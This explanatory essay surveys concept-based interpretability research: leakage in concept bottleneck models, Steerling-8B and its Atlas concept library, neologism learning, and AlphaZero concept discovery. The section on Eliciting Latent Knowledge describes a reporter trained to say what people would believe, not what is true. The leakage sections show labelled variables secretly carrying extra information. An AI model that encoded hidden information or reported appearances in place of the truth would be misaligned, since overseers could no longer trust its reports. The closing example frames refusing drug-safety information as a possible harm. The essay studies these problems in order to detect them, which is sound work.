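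Steerling-8B appears to lose much less capability than either of these models, partly because it makes less of the network readable. Its concept layer divides up the final vector, but the 32 transformer layers that compute that vector are unconstrained. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable. The weight-sparse models restrict every layer, so people can follow a computation from the input to the answer. The concept layer might be enough for an auditor who wants to know which topics influenced a sentence, but someone who wants to know how the model reached a decision would need something closer to the sparse circuits.

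### Can human concepts improve generalisation?

Replacing a model's input with a list of human concepts can't improve the best possible predictor, because *I*(*X*; *Y* | *C*) is never negative. But a real model with limited data is rarely close to the best possible predictor, and restricting it to human concepts may help if that steers it away from bad solutions. Some researchers hope that a model that divides the world as people do will learn from fewer examples or cope better with unfamiliar situations.

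*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The method uses a pretrained model that represents pictures and words as vectors in the same space, and a hierarchy of categories such as animal, mammal and cat. It describes a picture of a cat as a sum of steps down the hierarchy: the vector for "animal", the difference between "mammal" and "animal", and the difference between "cat" and "mammal". Similar methods without a hierarchy can choose any combination of concepts, so they sometimes include "vehicle" in the description of a cat picture.

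The hierarchy greatly reduces the number of possible explanations. A small tree with two branches at each of two levels has six categories below the root, which form 15 pairs but only four complete paths from top to bottom. With fewer explanations to choose from, a method should need fewer examples to find the right one. Nguyen and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than all the other interpretable methods they tested when examples were scarce, and better at identifying the correct concepts. With more data, its classification accuracy was competitive.

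This is limited support for the hope. The method outperformed other interpretable methods, which does not show that human concepts outperform an unrestricted network. The vectors also came from a model that had already learned to connect pictures with human language. The benefit may come from having any hierarchy, whoever designed it. When a dataset had no ready-made hierarchy, the researchers generated one automatically, and their method still identified concepts better. Comparing the human hierarchy with an equally neat one that groups the same categories differently would help separate these explanations.

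Human concepts might also help when conditions change. Suppose a sign that doctors recognise identifies a disease correctly 80% of the time in every hospital. A mark left by one hospital's scanner identifies it correctly 95% of the time there, because that scanner handles most of the sick patients, but only 50% of the time elsewhere, which is chance. A model restricted to the doctors' sign scores 80% everywhere. An unrestricted model trained in the first hospital could learn to use the mark instead, scoring 95% there and 50% in the next hospital. In that case, the restriction lowers accuracy by 15 points in the first hospital and raises it by 30 in the next.

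The gain in this example comes from the sign being reliable across hospitals, and not all human concepts are reliable. If doctors had instead listed a sign that holds only for their own patients and overlooked a subtle tissue pattern that holds for everyone, the restriction would do harm in both places. People have tried many of their concepts in a wide range of conditions, which is some reason to expect them to be reliable. To find out whether they are, developers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the list and test both on data from places not included in the training data.

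## Can a model use human labels and still mislead?

Enforcing human concepts can reduce a model's accuracy. It can also give readers a false picture of the model, if what the labelled variables encode differs from what their labels describe. Ordinary training can create this mismatch without the intention to deceive that lying requires, because encoding information beyond the label lowers the loss.

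### A bit in the decimals

Suppose two equally common species of bird both have red wings and differ only in their beaks. A bottleneck model has to name the species, but its only concept is "red wing". The correct label is always "yes", so it gives no information about the species. Suppose the network gives birds with hooked beaks a score of 0.99 and birds with straight beaks a score of 0.91. A person reads both as "yes", but the next part of the network can compare the score with 0.95 and name the species every time. The score carries one bit of information about the species that the label doesn't, which is called leakage.

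Training can reward leaking. The usual concept loss for a correct "yes" is −ln(score), which is 0.010 for a score of 0.99 and 0.094 for 0.91. Giving half the birds the lower score adds about 0.042 to the average concept loss, but the task loss falls from 0.69, the loss for guessing between two species, to nearly zero. If the model minimises the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, leaking lowers the total for any λ below about 16. A larger λ would not necessarily stop it, because scores of 0.98 and 0.99 could encode the same bit and add only 0.005 to the average concept loss.

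A user can now make the model less accurate by entering correct information. If the user confirms that each bird's wings are red by setting the score to 1, every bird scores above 0.95, so the model always names the hooked-beak species. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the score for grade may also carry information about spread. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to grade.

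Early work had found leakage when the two parts of a bottleneck model train together. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that it also occurs when the parts train separately. They trained a network on handwritten digits with no fours or fives to score two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", so the right answer was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It reached 69% accuracy, while the true labels would have allowed only 50%. The first network wasn't trained to help with this task, but its scores still varied along the main direction in which the pictures differed.

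In another experiment, the task was to predict whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the concepts covered only two of the numbers. A network given the true labels for those two achieved an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The bottleneck model reached 0.999, so its two scores must also have carried information about the third number. Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unlabelled unit to hold the missing concept. The unit did not reliably capture that concept, and the labelled units still leaked information.

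### Measuring a leak

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing a concept's score *ĉ* with its true label *c*. Their concepts-task leakage for one concept is

max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

where *I* is the information that one variable gives about another and *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer. In the red-wing example, the true label gives no information about the species, the score gives one bit, and the uncertainty is one bit. Leakage is therefore 1, the maximum, even though the concept is correct for every bird. A second measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much their true labels do.

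Ordinary accuracy does not always reveal these differences. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, giving the concept labels ten times as much weight in one as in the other. Both models predicted the concepts and the answer perfectly. They then replaced every concept score with its true value. The model with more weight on the labels did as well as a predictor trained on the true values, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. Across eight test settings, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. More weight on the concept labels reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight interfered with learning the task.

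*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, how far a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor that has the true concepts. The leaky bird model would score 50 percentage points. This measure detects only leaks that push a model above that predictor's accuracy, so it could miss leaks in a model that is otherwise poor.

### What it costs to stop the leak

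Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the bird example, but accuracy would fall to 50%. Developers would gain honesty but lose capability because the list is too short.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) shows how large this exchange can be on real photographs. Using only 22 concepts from the bird dataset, a bottleneck model whose final part was trained on the true labels identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3%. Their concept scores were almost equally good, with AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

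Adding concepts can narrow the gap in accuracy, but someone has to choose and label them, and a long list creates another way for information to leak. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million pictures, whatever the questions are. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the digits. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) therefore spreads the concepts over a decision tree, so that each decision uses only the concepts at its branching point. Random concepts can still keep the classes separable, but a tree with *m* branching points needs about *m* times as many of them as a single layer does.

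Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the usual concept loss only requires the label to be recoverable from its variable, so a variable that stored the entire picture could satisfy it. Their remedy is to add a penalty that makes the variable predictable from its label. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 for every "yes" and −3 for every "no", and any other variation raises the loss. Random noise also blurs small differences. If the task needs a concept missing from the labels, storing it in these variables would still reduce the task loss, so the penalty's weight matters, as λ did in the bird example.

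### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary, because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. It can be benign if the unlabelled part contains whatever the input reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts, and if each concept's own information stays in the component that a user edits. To encourage this, training also penalizes the error that remains after every labelled concept is set to its true value.

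The 73.3% model was trained with this extra loss, and corrections improved its accuracy. It also used the labelled concepts much as the non-leaky model did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 for two non-leaky models with different random seeds. Without the extra loss, the average overlap was only 2.0.

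These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins corrections. But the comparison of weights doesn't show what the 500 unlabelled units contribute, and they are the most likely source of the extra 26 points of accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a non-leaky model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. That is reasonable as long as readers know the explanation is partial.

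Users will also rarely correct every concept. Suppose a model must say whether the right lamp is on, and its only labelled concept is "left on", which it gets wrong 10% of the time. A residual channel records whether the model's value for the left lamp matches the right lamp. The concept and the residual together always give the correct answer, even when the value for the left lamp is wrong. If a user corrects a wrong value, the residual stays the same and the answer flips from right to wrong. Correcting every mistake would lower accuracy from 100% to 90%.

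This example violates the second condition for benign leakage. But in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that corrections can do unlimited harm even if the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly. They also trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the sequences the model at some point did worse than with no corrections.

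Verghese and colleagues then added a term that penalises any single correction that raises the loss. This reduced the share of harmful sequences to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The average size of the worst setback fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, so the harm that remained was usually slight. Both versions predicted the concepts a little less accurately than a model without either remedy.

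### Predicting every intervention under the wrong name

Madsen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Causal faithfulness requires that the variables in an explanation take part in the computation and that the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes them. The changes must be of a kind the model was trained to handle. Semantic faithfulness requires that each label accurately describes its variable. The labelled variables must also account for a stated minimum share of the prediction, and developers must report the rest.

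An explanation can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful. In one example, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender. Suppose it adds 2 points to the score of the word "he". The explanation then correctly predicts that deleting the variable will lower the score by 2. The prediction would be just as accurate if the label were "weather", because the calculation doesn't use the label. Tests of this kind therefore can't show whether the label is right. A researcher could check the label by comparing reports of men's and women's matches in the same sport. If the variable's value differs systematically between the two, the label "sports" is incomplete.

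A user could steer one network in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments by its concept labels but would be unwise to trust its readings of those concepts. The network trained without any loss for matching the labels. Instead, during training, the researchers overwrote some of its neurons with the true values of the 22 concepts, and the network had to predict the species from the result. After training, overwriting those neurons improved its predictions. But the neurons' own values matched the concepts with an average AUC of only 0.81, well below the 0.94 of the models with labelled concepts.

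The opposite failure is a variable that matches its label but hardly affects the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four kinds of concept model, with one run of each. An energy-based model scored 0.002 for concepts-task leakage, against 0.052 for a standard bottleneck. Its score was low because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model's answer also depends at least partly on its concepts.

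### Fitting the scores but losing the order

Many concepts are a matter of degree, so developers may train a variable to match people's scores. Suppose someone rates the roundness of three pebbles as 0.50, 0.52 and 0.90. One model gives 0.53, 0.51 and 0.90, with an average error of 0.013. Another gives 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, with an average error of 0.24. The first model's scores are much closer to the person's, but only the second model ranks the pebbles in the same order as the person.

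Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, found the same pattern in a toy experiment. Of three models, the one trained only to match the human scores had the smallest average error but reversed the most pairs. The one built to preserve the order reversed the fewest. Barbiero and colleagues argue that a score such as 1.3 for "size" means nothing by itself, and that a concept's meaning lies in which changes raise the score.

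The experiment used randomly assigned scores, so it doesn't show how often this happens with real concepts. Errors smaller than half the gap between two scores can't reverse their order, so reversals mainly affect near ties, which people may not agree on anyway. But a near tie can matter if a model uses "severity" to decide which of two patients to treat first.

Labels from other models can have a similar problem. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of one digit in increasingly strong shades of red and tested three vision-language models that researchers often use to label concepts. The models often got the order wrong, and two of them sometimes changed their answer when the pictures swapped places. The researchers then used the internal representation of the weakest model, Moondream2, to match each picture to the nearest of a set of reference pictures sorted by redness. This recovered the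 order perfectly, so the model's internal representation contained information that was missing from its answers.

### What an unlabelled residual hides

A residual channel could make the labels less likely to carry unlisted information, but it can also weaken the effect of editing them. Barbiero and colleagues measured this weakening in small language models they trained on children's stories with 623 concepts. Adding an unrestricted residual cut the average effect of changing a concept to about a third of what it was without one.

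Training the concept-based part on its own and using the residual only to correct its errors reduced this problem. Changing a concept then had about twice the effect it had with the unrestricted residual, and the effect was the same whether the residual was on or off. This design also lets developers measure how much worse the predictions become without the residual.

Reporting the residual's size, as Madsen and colleagues require, shows how much of a prediction the concepts leave unexplained, but not what the residual represents. As with the share reported for Steerling-8B, a small residual can still be decisive. For example, if the concepts add 9 points to each of the scores for "he" and "she", and the residual adds 1 point to "she", the residual makes up only 10% of the score for "she" but decides between the two words. For a choice like this, developers should report what contributed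 to the difference between the scores.

A small residual could also mean that the missing information has leaked into the labelled concepts. If developers reward a model for keeping its residual small, they need to measure leakage as well.

### The truth, or what people would believe?

In all these examples, someone could in principle check the labels. A harder problem arises when a model represents something that the people who label its training data can't see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A network predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Developers train a second system, the reporter, to read the network's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People provide the correct answers for situations they can judge.

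Two different reporters would pass this training. One translates what the network represents about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. They give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and the second answers that it is still there.

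Mistakes in the training data favour the second reporter, which imitates people. If people misjudge one case in a hundred, training penalises the translator for answering those cases correctly and rewards the imitator for repeating the mistake. Imitating people may also be easier to learn than translating an unfamiliar representation. The bird experiments don't test this argument, because annotators could see the features they were labelling.

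A unit called "diamond present" that is trained on people's judgments is a small reporter of this kind, and leakage would let its score carry more than those judgments. A score of 0.99 could mean that the diamond is there, and 0.91 that it is gone but looks present. Both scores count as "yes", so the unit would match the human labels while the rest of the network used the difference to tell whether the diamond is really there. A residual channel could carry the same information without changing the score.

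An imposed vocabulary makes a model more misleading when its labels record only how things look to people and the truth can reach the output by another route. It also does so when it has no label for what has gone wrong, such as "someone has tampered with the camera". The vocabulary helps when its labels come from checks that misleading appearances don't affect, such as opening the vault or examining tissue under a microscope. It can also help if predictions have to pass through concepts with rounded values and the training data include consequences of the truth, such as the weight on the vault floor. A variable that tracked only what people believe would then predict the weight badly whenever they were wrong.

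Asking a language model to write out its reasoning doesn't avoid the problem. Barbiero and colleagues, among others, have found that readable reasoning can differ from the computation that produces the answer.

### Do post hoc explanations mislead less?

Defenders of enforced concepts can reply that explanations made after training also mislead. Several incompatible explanations may fit one network, and Madsen and colleagues also point to errors in how researchers measure a word's influence on the output. Some methods calculate how the output responds to a tiny change in a word, although readers usually want to know what would happen without the word. Others replace the word with a blank or a random word, which can create an input unlike anything in training. The output may then change because the input is strange rather than because the missing word mattered.

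With enforced concepts, developers can measure leakage and test corrections because they choose each label in advance and usually have examples with known answers. Someone who names a sparse autoencoder's feature after reading a few passages has no known answers to check the name against. Madsen and colleagues also note that a fixed set of concepts gives separately trained models the same interface, although the same label could still leak different information in each.

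Post hoc methods have the advantage of not changing what the model learns. A researcher may misname a feature, but the model wasn't trained to make the feature match that name. Enforcing a label does train the model to match it, and the resulting variable can predict the label accurately while carrying other information. If nobody measures this leakage, a reader may have more reason to doubt an enforced label than its high accuracy suggests.

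Enforced vocabularies and post hoc tests can check each other. Mahinpei and colleagues tested an enforced vocabulary by training separate predictors to see whether each labelled unit also contained information about the other concepts. An auditor could likewise try to recover gender from the "sports" variable. Such a test can find only what someone thinks to look for, and it becomes less informative if developers train the model to pass it.

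## Whose factorization should be enforced?

Tests for leakage can show whether a variable called "harmful" carries more information than the labels people gave it, but not whether those people were the right ones to ask or whether "harmful" was a variable worth having. Shani describes a trade-off between concepts that people impose and concepts that come from the model. Imposed concepts may make a model easier to understand, but they limit what it can learn, and fixing them too early may merge distinctions it would otherwise have learned. The model's own concepts avoid this problem but may not match how people think.

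### Five candidates

Suppose a government agency uses a model to decide which benefit claims to investigate, and wants the model's reasons to be readable. The developers could choose the variables themselves, such as "income mismatch". They could instead take terms from fraud investigators, such as "undeclared partner", or from claimants, such as "hours change every week", which might explain an apparent income mismatch. They could also let the model form its own variables and translate them afterwards, or let several groups describe the same model, each in its own vocabulary.

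The people who oversee the model need a vocabulary that covers the decisions they have to make. Its variables should keep their meaning when developers retrain the model. People who object to a variable should be able to challenge it, and each variable's name should describe what it encodes. The table is a rough comparison on these four points.

| Vocabulary | Coverage | Stability | Openness to dispute | Risk of mislabelling |
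|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' list | What they anticipated | Fixed names, but meanings may shift | Low, unless they publish and revise it | Moderate, since labelled examples allow tests |
| Experts' terms | Professional judgments | Fixed names, but meanings may shift | Mainly within the profession | Lower where an independent check exists |
| Terms of those affected | Grounds for complaint or appeal | Fixed names, but meanings may shift | High | Higher where people label differently |
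| Model's own variables, translated | Potentially everything the model uses | Low | People can dispute the translation, not the variable | High, since few answers are known |
| Several vocabularies | Broadest of the human options | Depends on each list | Highest | More names to check, but conflicts can expose mistakes |

Claimants' terms aren't necessarily vaguer than experts'. Payslips can show whether someone's hours change every week, which may be easier to establish than whether they have an undeclared partner. But claimants are unlikely to list the signs of organised fraud they have never seen. Experts may also disagree with each other, as botanists and landscapers did about trees.

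The vocabulary also determines which complaints people can make. If the model has only an "income mismatch" variable, a claimant can argue that the figures do match. It's much harder to argue that the model should have distinguished irregular work from concealed income, because the model has no variable for that difference.

The model's own variables might include this distinction even if nobody had thought of it. But they are the least stable option, at least with current tools. Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same network with different seeds can learn quite different features. The agency might therefore have to retranslate many of the variables each time it repeated the analysis.

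### The case for a shared vocabulary

The strongest argument for one fixed human vocabulary has three premises:

1. Equally accurate models can work differently inside, so an explanation found after training depends on which model the training happened to produce.
2. If every model has to use the same list of variables, explanations of different models will at least use the same terms.
3. Oversight requires terms that stay the same from one model to the next.

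Madsen and colleagues argue for the first two, citing research by Brunet and colleagues in which models with nearly identical accuracy had contradictory explanations. Sometimes the same feature counted in favour of an outcome in one model and against it in another. Both explanations could be correct, because each describes a different model. If the agency retrained its model every year, "moved house recently" could raise a claimant's risk score one year and lower it the next.

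Fixing the vocabulary would not prevent this reversal. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that separate training runs still produce different parameters, and that only the interface stays the same. But a shared interface would make the reversal easy to spot, because "moved house recently" would appear in both years' explanations. If each year's model had its own set of unnamed features, someone would first have to match the features between the two models.

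Regulators also need common terms, because they can't write a general rule about feature 20,417 if that feature exists in only one model. Company accounts are useful partly because every firm reports revenue under the same heading, so investors don't have to learn a new vocabulary for each firm.

But a shared heading such as "revenue" isn't enough. One firm might count orders that customers have not yet paid for, while another counts only money received. Accounting standards therefore specify what revenue includes, and auditors check the figures. Without similar checks, a shared list of concepts ensures that models use the same labels, but not that their variables encode the same things. Two models that each match the human labels on 95% of test cases can disagree with each other on up to 10%, if they make their mistakes on different cases. They could disagree more often on cases unlike those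 in the test.

The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises the related worry that training Guide Labs' model of the same name on labelled concepts could make it appear interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. This seems too strong, because the model's concepts contribute directly to the scores of possible next tokens. However, the concepts' names may still be wrong or incomplete.

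Developers could address part of the objection by agreeing on test cases as well as names. Every model with a variable called "income mismatch" would have to give similar values on a public set of claims, including some the developers had not seen. This would extend the convention to what the names mean, but only for the kinds of cases in the test.

### How Atlas chose 33,732 concepts

The labelled concepts in Steerling-8B come from a library called Atlas. Madsen and colleagues built it because existing lists were too narrow, consisted of single words, or came from network activations that need not mean anything to people. Most of Atlas came from documents, and a language model did most of the describing:

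1. The team sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic writing, mathematics and code, and split them into 44 million short passages.
2. Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, gave each passage about 10 to 15 tags for its topic, purpose, tone and minor details. This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were different.
3. Another program placed tags with similar meanings close together and sorted them into 80,000 clusters. "Missing pet" and "missing dog", for example, would belong together.
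4. Mistral rated how coherent the clusters were, and the team discarded about 17,000 of them. Mistral then gave each remaining cluster a name and a one-sentence description.
5. The team merged near-duplicates over several rounds, using a language model to write a new name for each merged group. This left about 33,600 concepts.

A smaller model then learned to assign the concepts to new text and labelled the whole 1.5-trillion-token training corpus. Mistral also graded the results. On a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the passage), the smaller model's labels averaged 2.94 on passages it had not been trained on. The team counted a score of 2 as a success, although Mistral's instructions defined 2 as a weak or surface-level connection. People who rated small samples from the earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

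Madsen and colleagues write that the mix of topics reflects the corpus and not an editorial choice. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and technology and the social sciences for 15% each. But the team chose the corpus and balanced its sample across five document categories, including mathematics. Merging concepts also involves judgments about which differences matter. If "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented migrant" were merged, a language model would have to choose one name for both, and readers could not recover the difference from the label.

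The developers wrote the remaining 126 or so labels as fixed lists instead of deriving them from documents. About 80 of these labels are for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups, and 8 for topics related to alignment. The developers therefore had the most direct control over the labels closest to a safety auditor's concerns.

### Did people recognise the concepts?

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words most characteristic of the passages with that label. They measured this with

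lift(*w*, *c*) = P(*w* | *c*) / P(*w*)

where P(*w*) is how often the word *w* occurs overall and P(*w* | *c*) is how often it occurs in passages labelled with concept *c*. A word that is 50 times as common in those passages as elsewhere has a lift of 50.

Nine annotators saw only these words. They wrote their own names for the concepts and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They judged that the words did in 55% of responses, were unsure in 27%, and found the words incoherent in 17%. Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

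| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The Atlas names did better than the human ones, and both did much better than the names of other concepts. This is good evidence that Mistral was not just inventing plausible names. However, Mistral had more information than the human annotators. It named each cluster from 50 to 100 of its tags, while they had only the list of characteristic words. Some concepts also required expertise that the annotators may have lacked. Madsen and colleagues say the study validates the naming method, not every concept in the library. Only eight of the 33,732 labels are about alignment, so the sample probably included none of them.

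The study also tested names for existing groups. Nobody asked the annotators to divide the passages themselves, so the results don't show that they would have chosen these groups. A botanist could agree that "weed tree" is a good name for a group of trees and still have no use for the category.

### New words for people and machines

A larger library would not solve the problem if people have no words for some of the concepts a model uses. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines divide the world into different concepts and need new words, or neologisms, to communicate. Some would name human concepts for machines to learn, and others would name machine concepts for people to learn.

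Hewitt and colleagues give several reasons for preferring a new word to a familiar one. When researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it a sentiment neuron, which encourages people to assume that the neuron matches the human idea of sentiment. An unfamiliar name would remind them to check whether it does. A long description in existing words could also avoid this mistake, but Hewitt and colleagues argue that it would be cumbersome. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would find it hard to form ideas such as "houseboat". They also doubt that the gap between human and model concepts will close as models improve, since a system that can do what no person can is likely to have concepts that no person has.

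To test the idea, Hewitt and colleagues added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. They trained only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Each training example had a prompt containing the word, a preferred answer and a rejected one, so the word came to stand for whatever distinguished the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

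One new word stood for keeping to a requested length. When asked in plain English for 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, Gemma never complied on the test questions, but it often did when the new word replaced "ensure" in the request. Another new word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, while ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

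Both of these words express human wishes. To capture a machine concept, the researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Asking for the opposite could also produce a refusal, which fits the low scores that Gemma often gave its own refusals. People can learn something about Gemma's standards from this, but the difference in scores is small, and showing what the new word adds would require a comparison with the ordinary word "good".

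### Asking the model what a word means

A new word is little use to people unless they can find out what it means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple targets in a newer version of Gemma. To find out what the words meant, they asked the model for synonyms and asked it twelve open-ended questions. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers to these questions into one description.

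To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word. The table shows how much of the difference between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each version reproduced. A score of 100% means the answers matched the training examples on average.

| Target | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
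| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven targets | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions often worked nearly as well as the new words they replaced, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a person would understand the word correctly. For example, the description of the word for wrong answers included instructions to reply with a random word or a random string of characters. Those instructions would produce wrong answers, but they would mislead a reader who wanted to know what mistakes the new word causes.

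The clearest example came from an earlier, informal experiment. Hewitt and colleagues had trained Gemma on a new word for single-sentence answers, and Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini's answers from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never been trained on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" would pass a test of whether the label controls the model, but few people would guess that it means "brief".

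They also trained a new word for a concept with no everyday name: answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples instead. New words can therefore convey unfamiliar concepts between models, but the evidence that they can convey them to people is much weaker.

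Training a new word also doesn't make the model's internals more readable. It gives people another way to ask for something, but the variables that produce the answer stay the same. A developer could combine the two approaches by coining a word for an unfamiliar variable inside the model and teaching people what it means.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Existing words can describe some of the variables a model learns on its own. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts accurately from its activations. Guide Labs' post on concept discovery reports that some of the concepts Steerling-8B learned without labels were also easy to name, such as British spelling and the word "you" in six languages. However, these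 examples are also the ones that people are most likely to recognise.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones. They then searched for a direction in the activations, involving as few neurons as possible, along which the preferred continuation scored higher than the worse ones at each step.

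This produced many directions, so they applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero using positions that illustrated the concept, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second compared how well directions from AlphaZero's games and from human games could reconstruct each concept. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not represent them consistently better than human games did.

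Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and attempted new puzzles. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts without seeing names for them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
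| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% afterwards, with a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for surprising moves in general. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they also tested how much it learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games, and it learned less from those. A similar comparison for the grandmasters would have helped show whether they had learned the particular concepts.

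The grandmasters may have learned to use concepts that nobody could clearly describe. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provoked a small weakness near the opponent's king, which made it worthwhile to give up its queen several moves later. In another, it prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The method assigns both puzzles to the same concept, but Schut and colleagues admit it isn't immediately clear what the two have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

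This supports translation by example as an alternative to translation by label, but it takes a lot of work. Each concept took 12 puzzles and the attention of one of the world's best players. At that rate, the roughly 100,000 unlabelled concepts in Steerling-8B would require 1.2 million exercises. A benefit claimant could not be expected to take a course in the model's concepts before challenging a decision. Chess also has a fairly clear standard for whether a move is good, while a benefits decision might have no agreed answer for the exercises to teach.

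### What counts as "harmful"?

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes how overseers could use a fixed vocabulary to identify the concepts that contributed to a harmful output and then suppress those concepts while the model is running. The company's example is a prompt that leads Steerling-8B to give instructions for making explosive devices. Hardly anyone would dispute that this is harmful, so the example doesn't show what happens when people disagree about whether an output is harmful.

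Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to check street drugs for fentanyl, an opioid that can kill in very small doses. The chatbot could explain how test strips work or refuse. Imagine the developers define harm as helping with illegal activity, a group of emergency doctors defines it as making injury or death more likely, and people who use drugs define it as withholding safety information. The table shows which answers each group might call harmful.

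| Answer | Developers | Doctors | People who use drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives instructions for a bomb | yes | yes | no |
| Explains the test strips | yes | no | no |
| Refuses to explain the test strips | no | yes | yes |

The refusal appears harmless under the developers' definition alone, so an auditor searching the model's records for harmful answers would never find it, however accurately the variable matched its label. The doctors' definition would lead to the opposite decision about the test strips. The third definition classifies the refusal as harmful but not the bomb, so consulting only the people affected isn't enough.

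Training one variable on everyone's labels would hide the disagreement in a different way. If 60% of annotators called an answer harmful, the variable might take a value of 0.6. The same value could mean that everyone was mildly concerned, or that most people saw a serious danger and the rest saw none. A user who read "harmful: 0.6" could not tell which was true, or who had objected and why.

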